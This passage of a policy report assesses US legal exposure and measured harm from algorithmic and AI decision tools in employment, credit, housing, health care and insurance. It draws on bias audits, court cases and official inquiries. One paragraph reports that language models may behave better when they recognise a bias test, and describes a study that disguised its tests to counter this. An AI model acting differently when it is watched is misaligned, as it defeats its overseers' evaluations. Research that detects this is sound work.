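The victim of even a clear breach of a federal statute can sue under it only if Congress created a *private right of action*, and courts no longer assume that Congress meant to. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Sandoval* to end private disparate impact suits under Title VI. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), it applied similar reasoning to Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and held that patients could not sue to enforce its guarantee of a free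 choice of doctor. The same limit can apply to notice requirements. A borrower can sue a lender that fails to explain a refusal, but most courts have held that only government agencies, not tenants, can take action against a landlord who fails to give the notice required after a bad consumer report.

*Sovereign immunity* stops people from suing a state for money in federal court unless the state consents or Congress has validly removed that immunity, as it did for job discrimination. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), Illinois had been paying disability and old-age benefits later than federal rules required. The Supreme Court held that a federal court could order the state to follow the rules in the future but could not make it pay the benefits it had wrongly withheld. A lawsuit might therefore make the family's agency stop using its model but not recover the weeks of lost payments. The agency's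 own appeal process might recover them.

The family could also sue the officials personally, but under *qualified immunity*, officials owe damages only if they violated a right that was already clearly established. New software makes this harder to show, because earlier cases rarely involve similar facts. Cities and counties have no such immunity, but they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation.

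The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) *preempts*, or displaces, most state-law claims over health insurance provided by private employers. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), Juan Davila's plan would not pay for the painkiller his doctor had prescribed. He took a cheaper drug and ended up in hospital. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue for his injuries under Texas law. Under ERISA, a patient can generally recover the benefit the plan should have provided, here the price of the drug, but not compensation for injuries from going without it. An insurer that wrongly refuses treatment therefore risks little more than having to pay for it later, and it saves money whenever a patient doesn't challenge the refusal. ERISA preemption does not apply to government employees' plans or insurance that people buy for themselves.

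Federal courts also require a *concrete injury*. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over the false flag only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business. Nobody had seen the alerts in the other 6,332 people's files. A rental applicant whom a model scores wrongly may likewise have no case in federal court if the landlord never looked at the score. The job applicants in *Mobley* have a better argument, because Lin treated losing the chance to compete on equal terms as an injury in itself.

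Many companies also require customers and applicants to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Courts generally enforce these agreements under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, even when they forbid class actions, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Forbidding class actions especially hinders disparate impact claims, which need data about many people and are seldom worth bringing alone. Congress banned mandatory arbitration in home mortgages but not in most car loans or credit cards. Government agencies can still sue because they never signed the agreements.

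Finally, many people never find out that software was involved in the decision. The iTutorGroup applicant discovered the age limit only by submitting a second application. A worker usually has 180 or 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC, depending on the state, and may miss the deadline before suspecting anything. Most of the people who joined the *Mobley* collective may not know whether Workday's AI scored them. A usage policy can lower this barrier more easily than the others, by requiring deployers to disclose their use of AI.

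### Exposure scores by domain

The scores below describe a US deployer's exposure in December 2026, on the scale from the start of this report. They also count claims over decisions that people made without software, because the law seldom treats these differently and there are too few AI cases to score on their own. Employment therefore scores 3, although nobody appears to have won a trial over an AI hiring tool. Credit scores 2 but would have scored 3 before 2025, because federal agencies then regularly obtained settlements from lenders. Insurance and health care each combine strong claims with weak ones, so each has a second score, in brackets, for the exception.

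| Domain | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 3 | Discrimination claims regularly end in settlements or back pay |
| Credit | 2 | The CFPB has rejected disparate impact claims, and arbitration clauses are common outside mortgages |
| Housing | 3 | Fair Housing Act suits regularly end in settlements, and losing defendants usually pay the tenant's lawyers |
| Insurance | 2 (3 for unpaid claims) | Insurers may lawfully treat people differently by risk, but a policyholder can sue for breach of contract |
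| Health care | 2 (3 for injuries from negligent treatment) | ERISA limits what most patients with employer coverage can recover after a refusal |
| Public benefits | 2 | Courts can order fairer procedures, but immunity often blocks compensation |
| Education | 2 | Courts defer to schools' academic judgments, and students cannot bring disparate impact suits under Title VI |
| Immigration | 1 | Congress has barred courts from reviewing many discretionary decisions, even those based on factual mistakes |
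| Civil courts | 1 | Judges are immune from damages, so the usual remedy is an appeal |
| Criminal courts | 1 | Judges and prosecutors are immune for their work in a case, so the usual remedy is an appeal |
| Policing | 2 | Cities sometimes pay for wrongful arrests, but qualified immunity protects many officers |

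## Measured harm in hiring, lending and housing

Employers and landlords face more legal exposure than most deployers, but AI tools don't necessarily do more harm in hiring and housing than people would. Some commercial hiring software has turned away Black and Asian applicants at much higher rates than other applicants. In tests, the newest language models, the ones usage policies cover, usually show small racial gaps or none, and several favour the groups that human employers tend to reject.

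The evidence comes from two kinds of study. In the first, researchers give a model invented applications that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's name, so they can tell what that detail changes. Nobody gains or loses a job or a loan in these tests. The second kind examines decisions about real applicants, who also differ in their qualifications and finances, so a gap between groups is harder to interpret.

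### How much human employers discriminate

Economists have long tested employers by answering job adverts with fictitious CVs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses two of these experiments as benchmarks for AI. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that in Boston and Chicago, CVs with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names (about 9.7% against 6.5%). Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

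*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that those companies called back 23–25% of applicants, so a Black name reduced the chance of a callback by about 7%. The gap in Boston and Chicago would fail the four-fifths rule (6.5 ÷ 9.7 = 0.67), while the later gap would pass it easily. A model that treats Black applicants somewhat worse than white ones can therefore still be an improvement on the recruiters it replaces. But the later gap may not reflect only human decisions, because some of the 108 companies probably used screening software.

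### Tests of language models on CVs

In the best-known early test, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can measure how closely a CV matches a job advert. In a 2025 summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, they report that some of the systems discriminated significantly by race and gender, especially against Black men. Embedding models only measure similarity, so these results are weak evidence about a current chatbot that reads a CV and gives a verdict.

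Gao and colleagues tested 14 chatbot-type models released between 2023 and 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level job adverts, identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, and asked each model whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. It gave both candidates the same answer in the other 94% of pairs, so the gap was:

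(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names.

| Who decided | White callback rate minus Black callback rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago (2004) | 3.2 |
| 108 large US companies (2022) | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.0 |
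| GPT-4o mini (2024) | −0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.1 (not statistically significant) |

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think developers overcorrected when training bias out of their models and then became more accurate, but they did not test this explanation. A model that favours Black or female candidates still harms the people it passes over, and Title VII protects white and male applicants too.

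In such tests, a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, addressed this by hiding the racial comparison in some of their 40,726 requests to five recent models. When asked what a request was for, the models identified the obvious tests as bias tests 89% of the time and the disguised ones 2% of the time. Neither version revealed a racial gap in hiring. The models shortlisted about 56% of candidates, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white names, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers used only 12 invented CVs, and a name is a weak signal of race compared with everything a real CV contains.

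The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained about a ninth of a place on average. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a similar problem with 210 CVs, 14 job roles and four models. They found little or no bias by name, including Indian surnames associated with caste, but swapping the order of two CVs significantly changed which one a model picked. An employer that always lists candidates alphabetically could disadvantage people at the end of the alphabet for years, and those people would usually have no discrimination claim.

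*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an audit of six freely downloadable models including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, is the main recent exception. The models scored non-white candidates much lower when a job advert contained coded language suggesting that outsiders were unwelcome, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. But the main cause of the lower scores was an explicit label stating the candidate's race or gender, which few employers would include. The result is most worrying for employers that run such models themselves, often without any binding usage policy.

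### What happened to real applicants

The largest study of real screening decisions, by Bommasani and colleagues, uses records from pymetrics, a company that had job applicants play online games measuring traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model (not a language model) to recognise people who played like at least 50 of the client's current employees. The data covers 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software recommended about 58% of applications, and employers were likely to reject the rest without anyone looking at them.

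Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates, 0.90, passes the four-fifths rule, but US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. If the software had recommended all applicants for the affected positions at the rate of the most successful group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates. These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

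Some applicants were also rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants independently, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times (0.418⁴ = 0.03). The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for other employers. When they made the same calculation for the 108 companies in the earlier experiment, the researchers found that rejections were no more connected than chance would predict.

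A shared screening tool can therefore turn one poor result into many rejections, and this can happen to people of any race. Applying more widely helps, since when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 11% of them. But an applicant would need about 25 applications to reduce the chance of getting no recommendations below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

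Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict good work, so it is unknown how many of the rejections were mistakes. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers also could not observe whom these employers would have chosen without the software. Human judgment is not always better. Roy and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and co-authors (2018) that linked managers overriding a hiring test's recommendations to employees leaving sooner.

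The clearest harm in hiring came from much simpler software, which applied age limits to applicants in the *iTutorGroup* case. A recruiter without those limits could have interviewed some of the people the software rejected.

### Mortgage lenders

Mortgages allow a better comparison between software and people because lenders report applications to the government. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines loans that government-backed companies buy or the government insures. These arrangements remove most of the lender's risk from default, so lenders have little reason to charge equally risky borrowers different rates. Black and Hispanic borrowers still paid higher interest than white borrowers with the same risk, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year.

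*FinTech* lenders, which process applications online with algorithms, did only slightly better. Their racial gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought. Their gaps were smaller on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves many buyers with small deposits. An earlier working paper had estimated that the gap was about 40% smaller at algorithmic lenders, so the published study is weaker evidence that algorithms reduce racial gaps.

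The evidence on refusals is more encouraging. About 18% of Black mortgage applicants were refused in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the white rate. But *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) found that differences in credit scores, debts and other risk factors explained most of the gap. Black applicants were refused 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar white applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. A study using comparable data from the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. The remaining gap may partly reflect risks that the researchers could not see, since it was close to zero at the least strict lenders.

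Most lenders now run applications through automated systems that are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. Lenders can override the system's recommendation, and many apply stricter rules of their own. Automation may have helped reduce discrimination, but Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence that online lenders had smaller unexplained gaps than lenders who met borrowers in person. They attribute the improvement since the 1990s mainly to better compliance with fair lending law, and caution that discrimination could increase again if enforcement weakened. Low measured harm in mortgage lending may therefore partly result from high legal exposure, which makes it hard to treat the two as independent.

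Researchers also disagree about how far differences in risk explain the gap. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), which covers the same two years, found that controlling for credit scores, income, down payments and other factors removed only about half of it. Neither study can settle whether the risk factors themselves are fair, since low income and poor credit can result from discrimination elsewhere.

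### When the credit record is the problem

A credit score can be accurate on average and still lead lenders to refuse safe borrowers. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) studies scores that are less precise for people with few past loans or accounts, who are more likely to be poor or from a minority group.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with less than a 5% chance of default. It receives 1,000 applications from people with long credit histories and 1,000 from people with thin files. In each group, 500 people have a 2% chance of default and 500 have a 10% chance.

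| Group | What the score shows | Approved | Safe borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit histories | 2% for half and 10% for half | 500 | 0 |
| Thin files | 6% for everyone | 0 | 500 |

The scores are right on average in both groups, but the lender refuses 500 safe borrowers because it cannot tell them apart from the risky ones. A loan officer reading the same thin files would have the same difficulty. The lender needs better information, such as a record of rent payments, more than it needs another reviewer.

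More sophisticated models help only to a limited extent. In a 2022 study that Bhutta and colleagues cite, Fuster and co-authors found that better predictions could slightly reduce racial gaps in mortgage refusals. But machine learning also widened the gaps in interest rates, because white borrowers gained more from the better predictions.

Simple errors in records also hurt people. The software behind the false alerts in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* compared only first and last names, so a human reviewer who also checked dates of birth could have cleared many of the people it flagged.

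### Tests of language models on loans

Early language models treated Black borrowers worse than real lenders did, at least when the application stated the borrower's race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) varied only the stated race and credit score in 1,000 real mortgage applications. GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. For a borrower with a below-average credit score and a typical loan, the difference in rates would cost about $35,700 over 30 years.

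Lenders would not normally tell a model the applicant's race, so a second experiment used names instead. The approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap to 0.10. All eight models tested, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, recommended higher rates when the application said the borrower was Black. GPT-4 Turbo also approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds, but did not treat men and women differently.

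Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the instructions eliminated the racial gap in approvals and reduced the interest gap by about 60%. In a separate sample of 1,000 approved loans, real lenders charged similar rates to Black and white borrowers with similar credit, and so did the model when it was not given their race. The model's recommended rates also helped predict which borrowers would fall behind on payments. Depending on the version, the AI lender therefore ranged from about as fair as the human lenders to much less fair.

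Later tests that varied applicants' names have mostly not found the gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave freely downloadable models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name, and found no racial difference in approvals. They used half as many pairs as Bowen and colleagues, so they could have missed a gap of 1.3 points. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant racial gaps in lending, though they could not rule out a small penalty when models ranked borrowers. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found different interest rates when the application stated the borrower's race, but the gaps varied by model and were generally smaller with more detailed instructions.

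Ordinary mistakes may now be a bigger problem than bias. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that mortgage companies have begun using AI agents to help process applications. On its test of this work, the best commercial model scored 80.8% on a measure that counts both missed items and false alarms. The score does not measure how many borrowers would be wrongly refused, and newer models may do better. But a lender that relied on such a system without checking it would make many mistakes about borrowers of every race. The researchers also found that the models tended to link non-English names with being foreign.

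### Tenant screening

Researchers have measured much less of the harm in housing. The best evidence comes from individual cases, such as the CoreLogic report that kept Mikhail Arroyo in a nursing home and the SafeRent score that kept Mary Louis out of a flat. A person reading Arroyo's full record might well have let him move in.

These cases do not show how often screening reports are wrong, or whether Black tenants suffer more errors. Other complaints are weaker evidence. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists a 2024 complaint that a tool from Tenant Turner stopped people with housing vouchers from booking viewings, but the government had not yet ruled on the allegation.

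Some of the lending evidence also applies to housing, because landlords use credit scores too. A thin credit file could therefore keep someone from getting a flat as well as a loan. The score may be even less useful to a landlord than to a lender, because it measures debt repayment rather than rent payment.

A fairer score may not be enough to narrow racial gaps in housing aid. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, replaced a widely used questionnaire with an algorithm that helps decide who gets aid. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, found that the new tool gave different racial groups similar scores and that staff decisions followed the scores more closely than before, but they found no evidence that racial gaps in who received help had narrowed. The tool ranks people for public assistance, so the result may not apply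 to private landlords.

There is also no good estimate of what landlords would do without screening software. Some would read references like Mary Louis's, and others would reject applicants because of their names. The software could reduce discrimination overall and still make serious mistakes about individuals.

### How many people language models turn down

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people language models reject for jobs, loans or homes. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, but that figure covers every kind of algorithm. The 1.1 billion rejections in the *Workday* case include decisions that recruiters made themselves.

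Without a count, nobody can use these test results to estimate total harm. The tests also mostly use short instructions and invented applicants. An employer may ask a model to favour candidates who resemble its best staff, which could disadvantage older or disabled people in ways that changing an applicant's name would not reveal.

### Harm scores by domain

The table uses the harm scale from the start of this report. The score in brackets covers language models alone and is lower in every domain, because the documented harm came from older tools, such as pymetrics' games and SafeRent's formula, which providers' usage policies do not govern.

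None of the three domains scores 3, which requires severe harm documented on a large scale. Bommasani and colleagues' data covers millions of applications, but they could not show how many rejections were mistakes, and most applicants lost only a chance at one job. Mikhail Arroyo's loss was severe, but nobody knows how many others have suffered a similar one.

| Domain | Harm | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
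| Employment | 2 (1) | Age limits in software shut out qualified people, and a shared screening tool rejected some applicants repeatedly; recent language models show little bias by name but are sensitive to the order of CVs |
| Credit | 2 (1) | False alerts in credit reports reached businesses, although algorithmic lenders have price gaps no larger than other lenders'; language models have shown racial gaps and made many errors in tests |
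| Housing | 2 (0) | Screening reports and scores have kept individual tenants out of homes, but there is no good evidence yet on language models |

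## Measured harm in health care and insurance

Software can harm patients by underestimating how ill they are, or by leading an insurer to refuse treatment their doctor ordered. Researchers have measured the first harm well in at least one widely used product. Coverage refusals affect far more people, and insurers often reverse them on appeal, but nobody has shown how many of the wrong refusals software caused.

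### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many US hospitals run programmes that give their sickest patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to predict who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

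The algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost, without using race, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients had worse access to care. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other cannot easily take time off work for appointments and costs $8,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the second person lower.

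The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. To simulate a ranking without this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

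A comparison of selection rates, the usual first step in a disparate impact claim, would not have revealed the problem. The algorithm selected Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample, at a higher rate than white patients. But Black patients were also much sicker, so they should have made up an even larger share of those selected.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that a study of one algorithm at one hospital may not apply elsewhere. But the developer found the same bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of cost and health. Among patients with the same score, this version reduced the excess of chronic conditions in Black patients by 84%. A doctor checking individual scores could easily have overlooked the original fault, because each score was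 a reasonable prediction of cost. The study did not measure how many patients became sicker because they missed the programme.

### Later audits of clinical models

Hospitals can now look for this kind of error with much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for choosing what a model should predict, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of those in an insurance claims dataset. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) explains that adding more information about each patient can make a model worse if the model predicts the wrong thing. For example, including a patient's distance from a clinic may improve a prediction of cost but make the score a poorer guide to illness.

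The concern extends beyond race to income. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) cites studies in which models predicting intensive care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse for poorer people. It also notes that hospitals have no agreed method for routinely checking models for bias.

Language models have also shown bias in tests of medical decision making. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) reports tests of nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases in which only the description of the patient's background varied. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income. They also recommended mental health assessments for some patients labelled as LGBTQ+ about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. No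 real patient received this advice, and newer models may do better, as they have in hiring.

### The suits against UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older and some disabled people. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

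Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let a tool called nH Predict override patients' doctors. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool. The documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. Potter is a prominent critic of insurers, but the documents are stronger evidence than the complaint alone. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

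No court has decided who is right. The judge dismissed most of the claims in 2025 because Medicare law displaced them. The remaining claims concern UnitedHealthcare's plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth's legal exposure therefore comes largely from its promise that people would make these decisions, and the plaintiffs could win without proving how often the tool was wrong.

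*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) measures the plaintiffs' losses partly by the extra premiums members paid for a service they did not receive. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that courts cannot award damages based on rates an insurer has filed with a regulator. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class action status, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

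Humana also used nH Predict and faces a similar class action. The suit against Cigna concerns a simpler system called PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one that Cigna accepts for the procedure. In 2023 ProPublica reported, based on company records, that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and does not use AI. Cigna can still say that a doctor signed every refusal, which might satisfy a rule that only requires human review. All three insurers were still defending their cases in September 2026, according to Potter.

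### What official inquiries found

In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee reported on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It focused on post-acute care, the nursing or rehabilitation that people need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for this care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. Humana refused post-acute care in 2022 at more than 16 times its rate for all care. The timing makes it plausible that automation contributed, but the subcommittee did not establish how many refusals automation caused or how many were wrong.

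The health department's Office of Inspector General later examined prior authorization requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers, which covered 29.3 million people (PALTmed, 2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that the insurers refused 12% of requests for nursing facilities, 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% for long-term care hospitals. A refusal delayed care by five to six days on average. Insurers' refusal rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%, which suggests that the outcome depended on the patient's insurer as well as their health.

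These figures include refusals made without AI, so they cannot show whether nH Predict or any other tool increased refusals. The Inspector General attributed some high refusal rates to contractors that decided requests for insurers, according to MedCity News (2026), but the contractors' staff or policies, rather than their software, could still be the cause.

### Why appeals do not give the error rate

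The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, which many people have repeated as a "90% error rate". But it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The appeals don't show whether the other 9,980 refusals were right.

The same calculation works for the Inspector General's figures. The lowest possible error rate in the table counts only the reversed refusals as mistakes, while the highest also counts every refusal that nobody appealed.

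| Refusals | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | Almost 100% |

The reversal rate for nursing facilities is more than twice that for rehabilitation, but the lowest possible error rates are similar because fewer people appealed nursing facility denials. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would put the true error rates nearer the bottom of each range. But some patients with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal or have no one to help them.

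A reversal does not prove that the first decision was a mistake either, because the doctor may have sent missing records afterward. KFF adds that insurers may reverse a denial to avoid an independent review that could lower their public quality ratings.

A better method is to have independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The Inspector General did this for refusals from one week in June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That sample covered many kinds of care and predates some of the newer software, so it cannot settle the dispute over nH Predict. But it is good evidence that insurers wrongly refuse care to many people. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to Xu (2026), so a 13% error rate would mean that more than 500,000 of those refusals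 were wrong.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required prior authorization until January 2026, when it began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private contractors in the pilot use AI to help review requests for 13 services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. A clinician must review every refusal.

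The contractors have a financial reason to refuse requests. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that they earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, though they lose the payment if the patient wins an appeal. Poor quality scores reduce their pay by only 5–10%, according to records that EFF, a digital rights group, obtained by suing Medicare. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

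In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. These figures come from a Washington Post analysis that AASM, a sleep medicine association, cites in its account of EFF's lawsuit. If the two Texas figures cover the same requests, human reviewers approved more than half of those that were not approved at first. The comparison with Medicare Advantage is less informative, because WISeR targets services that Medicare suspects are wasteful.

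Delays are the best-documented harm. Contractors were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive in about two weeks. Doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited. Most of these patients would not have needed approval under the old system, so the delays left them worse off than they would have been without the change.

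Many of the problems had little to do with a model's judgment. Medicare's warning letters to four contractors describe backlogs, missing decision letters and an online portal that did not open on time. One contractor, Innovaccer, had planned to approve every request automatically until it finished its software. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

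WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal, but opponents will have another chance to stop the pilot when the current government funding law expires on 11 December.

### Home and car insurance

The evidence on other kinds of insurance is thinner. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in 2022, two Black homeowners in Illinois allege that State Farm's fraud-detection software subjects Black customers' claims to more scrutiny and delay. They rely on a survey of about 800 customers, in which Black homeowners were 39% more likely than white homeowners to report having to submit extra paperwork. In 2023 a federal judge allowed part of their Fair Housing Act claim to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The survey suggests that Black and white homeowners have different experiences with State Farm, but it cannot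 show that the software is the reason.

In 2017, ProPublica compared car insurance premiums in four states and found that some insurers charged up to 30% more in mostly minority neighbourhoods than in other areas with similar accident costs. Insurers disputed the method. The analysis covered conventional pricing formulas, so it does not show whether AI would widen or narrow the gap.

### The law on clinical tools and refusals

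Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied this ban to tools that support clinical decisions. From May 2025, it required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so a hospital searching for such tools could have missed it.

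The general ban might still apply to such an algorithm, but patients would struggle to enforce it. Section 1557 uses the remedies of older laws such as Title VI, so several courts have held that patients cannot sue over unintended racial effects.

Some states regulate refusals of coverage directly. Since 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas forbids reviewers from using an automated system to make such a refusal, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each one individually. These laws let software approve care, much like Anthropic's exception for favourable decisions.

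State laws don't protect many of the patients described above, because federal law generally overrides them for Medicare Advantage. ERISA also shields employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves from state laws, and most Americans with insurance through a job have this kind of plan. For Medicare Advantage, a federal rule requires a physician or other suitable professional to review refusals on medical grounds. That rule was in force in June 2024, so a professional should have reviewed the refusals in the Inspector General's figures.

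### Harm scores by domain

Health care in the earlier tables includes refusals of medical treatment, so the first two rows below divide that domain. Coverage decisions would score 3 if there were good evidence that software rather than stricter company policies had caused wrongful refusals on a large scale. As before, the score in brackets is for language models alone.

| Domain | Harm | Main reason |
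|---|---|---|
| Health care: medical decisions | 2 (1) | A widely used algorithm passed over sicker Black patients for extra help; language models changed their advice with patients' backgrounds in tests |
| Health care: coverage decisions | 2 (0) | WISeR has delayed treatment and insurers have wrongly refused care, but the share due to software is unknown; no good evidence isolates language models |
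| Insurance: home and car | 1 (0) | Studies have found racial gaps in claims handling and prices, but have not shown that software caused them |

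## Measured harm in benefits, schools, policing and the courts

Nobody knows how many wrongful refusals of medical care software has caused, but governments have reviewed large caseloads of automated benefit decisions and counted the mistakes. They found severe harm to many thousands of people. Most of the damage came from fixed rules and simple arithmetic, not from models that learn from data. People who got their money back mostly did so through public inquiries, political decisions or claims about unfair procedure, because discrimination law did not fit what had happened to them.

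### Michigan's fraud findings

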